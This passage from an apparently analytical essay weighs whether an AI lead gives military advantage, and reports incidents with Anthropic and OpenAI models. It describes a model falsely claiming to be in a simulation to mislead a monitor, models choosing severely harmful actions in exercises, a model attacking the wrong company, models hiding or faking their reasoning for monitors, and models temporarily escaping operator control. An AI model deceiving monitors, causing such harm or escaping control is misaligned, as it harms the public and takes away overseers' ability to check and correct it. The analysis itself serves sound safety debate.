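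Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's false claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor.

The newer models themselves behave better. In a simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the 30 percent figure may exaggerate the danger, because in a similar simulation the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings weren't real.

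### Reliability and military advantage

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when Claude has its usual safeguards and has not been told to carry out a cyberattack. But armed forces may want a model for cyberattacks and would then have to switch off some of those safeguards, so this assessment offers them little reassurance. If a military system made Opus 4.7's mistake of attacking a company because the name matched, it might hit a hospital or a neutral country.

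A more capable model can be a worse weapon. Suppose an American model hits the right target in 85 percent of missions and the wrong one in 10 percent, while a less capable Chinese model hits the right target in 65 percent and the wrong one in 2 percent. If hitting the wrong target does five times as much harm as hitting the right one does good, each mission is worth on average 0.35 to the Americans and 0.55 to the Chinese, counting a hit on the right target as 1. The American model is the better weapon only if hitting the wrong target does less than two and a half times as much harm as hitting the right one does good.

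A government fighting for its survival might accept that trade. The Pentagon's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment makes most sense if mistakes do little harm. Armies already use imperfect weapons and tired soldiers, so it would be unreasonable to demand that AI never make a mistake.

But commanders can plan for a weapon that fails one time in ten only if they know how often it fails, and when. Anthropic's experience suggests that they can't yet learn this from tests. Copies of one model also have the same faults, so thousands of them could make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do. Commanders could have a person approve every attack, but that would slow the system to human speed, and speed is one of the main reasons for wanting it.

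An unreliable model is more useful when people can check its work. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so no one has to trust the model.

Some military work is similar. Engineers can test an AI-designed drone before they build thousands, although a test might not reveal a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. A state could therefore gain a good deal from a model it would never allow to run an operation. This weakens the claim that a lead is worthless without reliable control.

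### Models that may be too dangerous to release

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

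The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills doesn't specify how many employees "many" refers to, and the companies have not published the test results. If the sources are right, the problem has worsened in one important respect since the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, in which it found no attempt at concealment.

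Neither company's reply contradicted them. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Anthropic is right that internal use also carries risks. A model that helps write code and run experiments inside a company has access to much of what a thief would want, and if it misbehaves, it could damage the next model too. Reserving the best models for internal use would protect the public from some misuse and make the models harder to distill, but the company would still have to control them.

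### How much each condition has mattered

Advocates of speed can point out that the United States has kept its lead despite all this. In the known cases, nobody lost model weights. American companies released better models within months of the incidents, and on December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index that Raschka uses.

Speed also brings in revenue that can pay for safety and security. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. A poorer company could hardly have afforded that, and a company with weaker models would have had a less capable reviewer.

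However, these companies didn't pursue primacy unconditionally. They investigated and published their failures and, in the autumn, delayed some of their own training. Their success shows that a company can move very fast while taking some precautions, as advocates of conditional primacy would expect. It doesn't show how a company that took no precautions would have done.

Protection from copying has more evidence behind it than any other condition for keeping a lead. Chinese companies have probably gained some time from distillation, though nobody knows how much. A rival that stole the weights would almost certainly have the model, but theft by a state is still a forecast.

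Control has already affected the value of the lead. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April, and by November employees at two companies doubted that their best models could be released at all. But no state has yet lost its position because it lost control of its AI. In 2026 American models temporarily escaped their operators' control, and America stayed ahead because the damage was small.

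There is even less evidence about the other two conditions. No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project, so the idea that a commanding lead would provoke an attack rests on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons. No government has had an AI lead large enough to test whether its courts and legislature could still restrain it.
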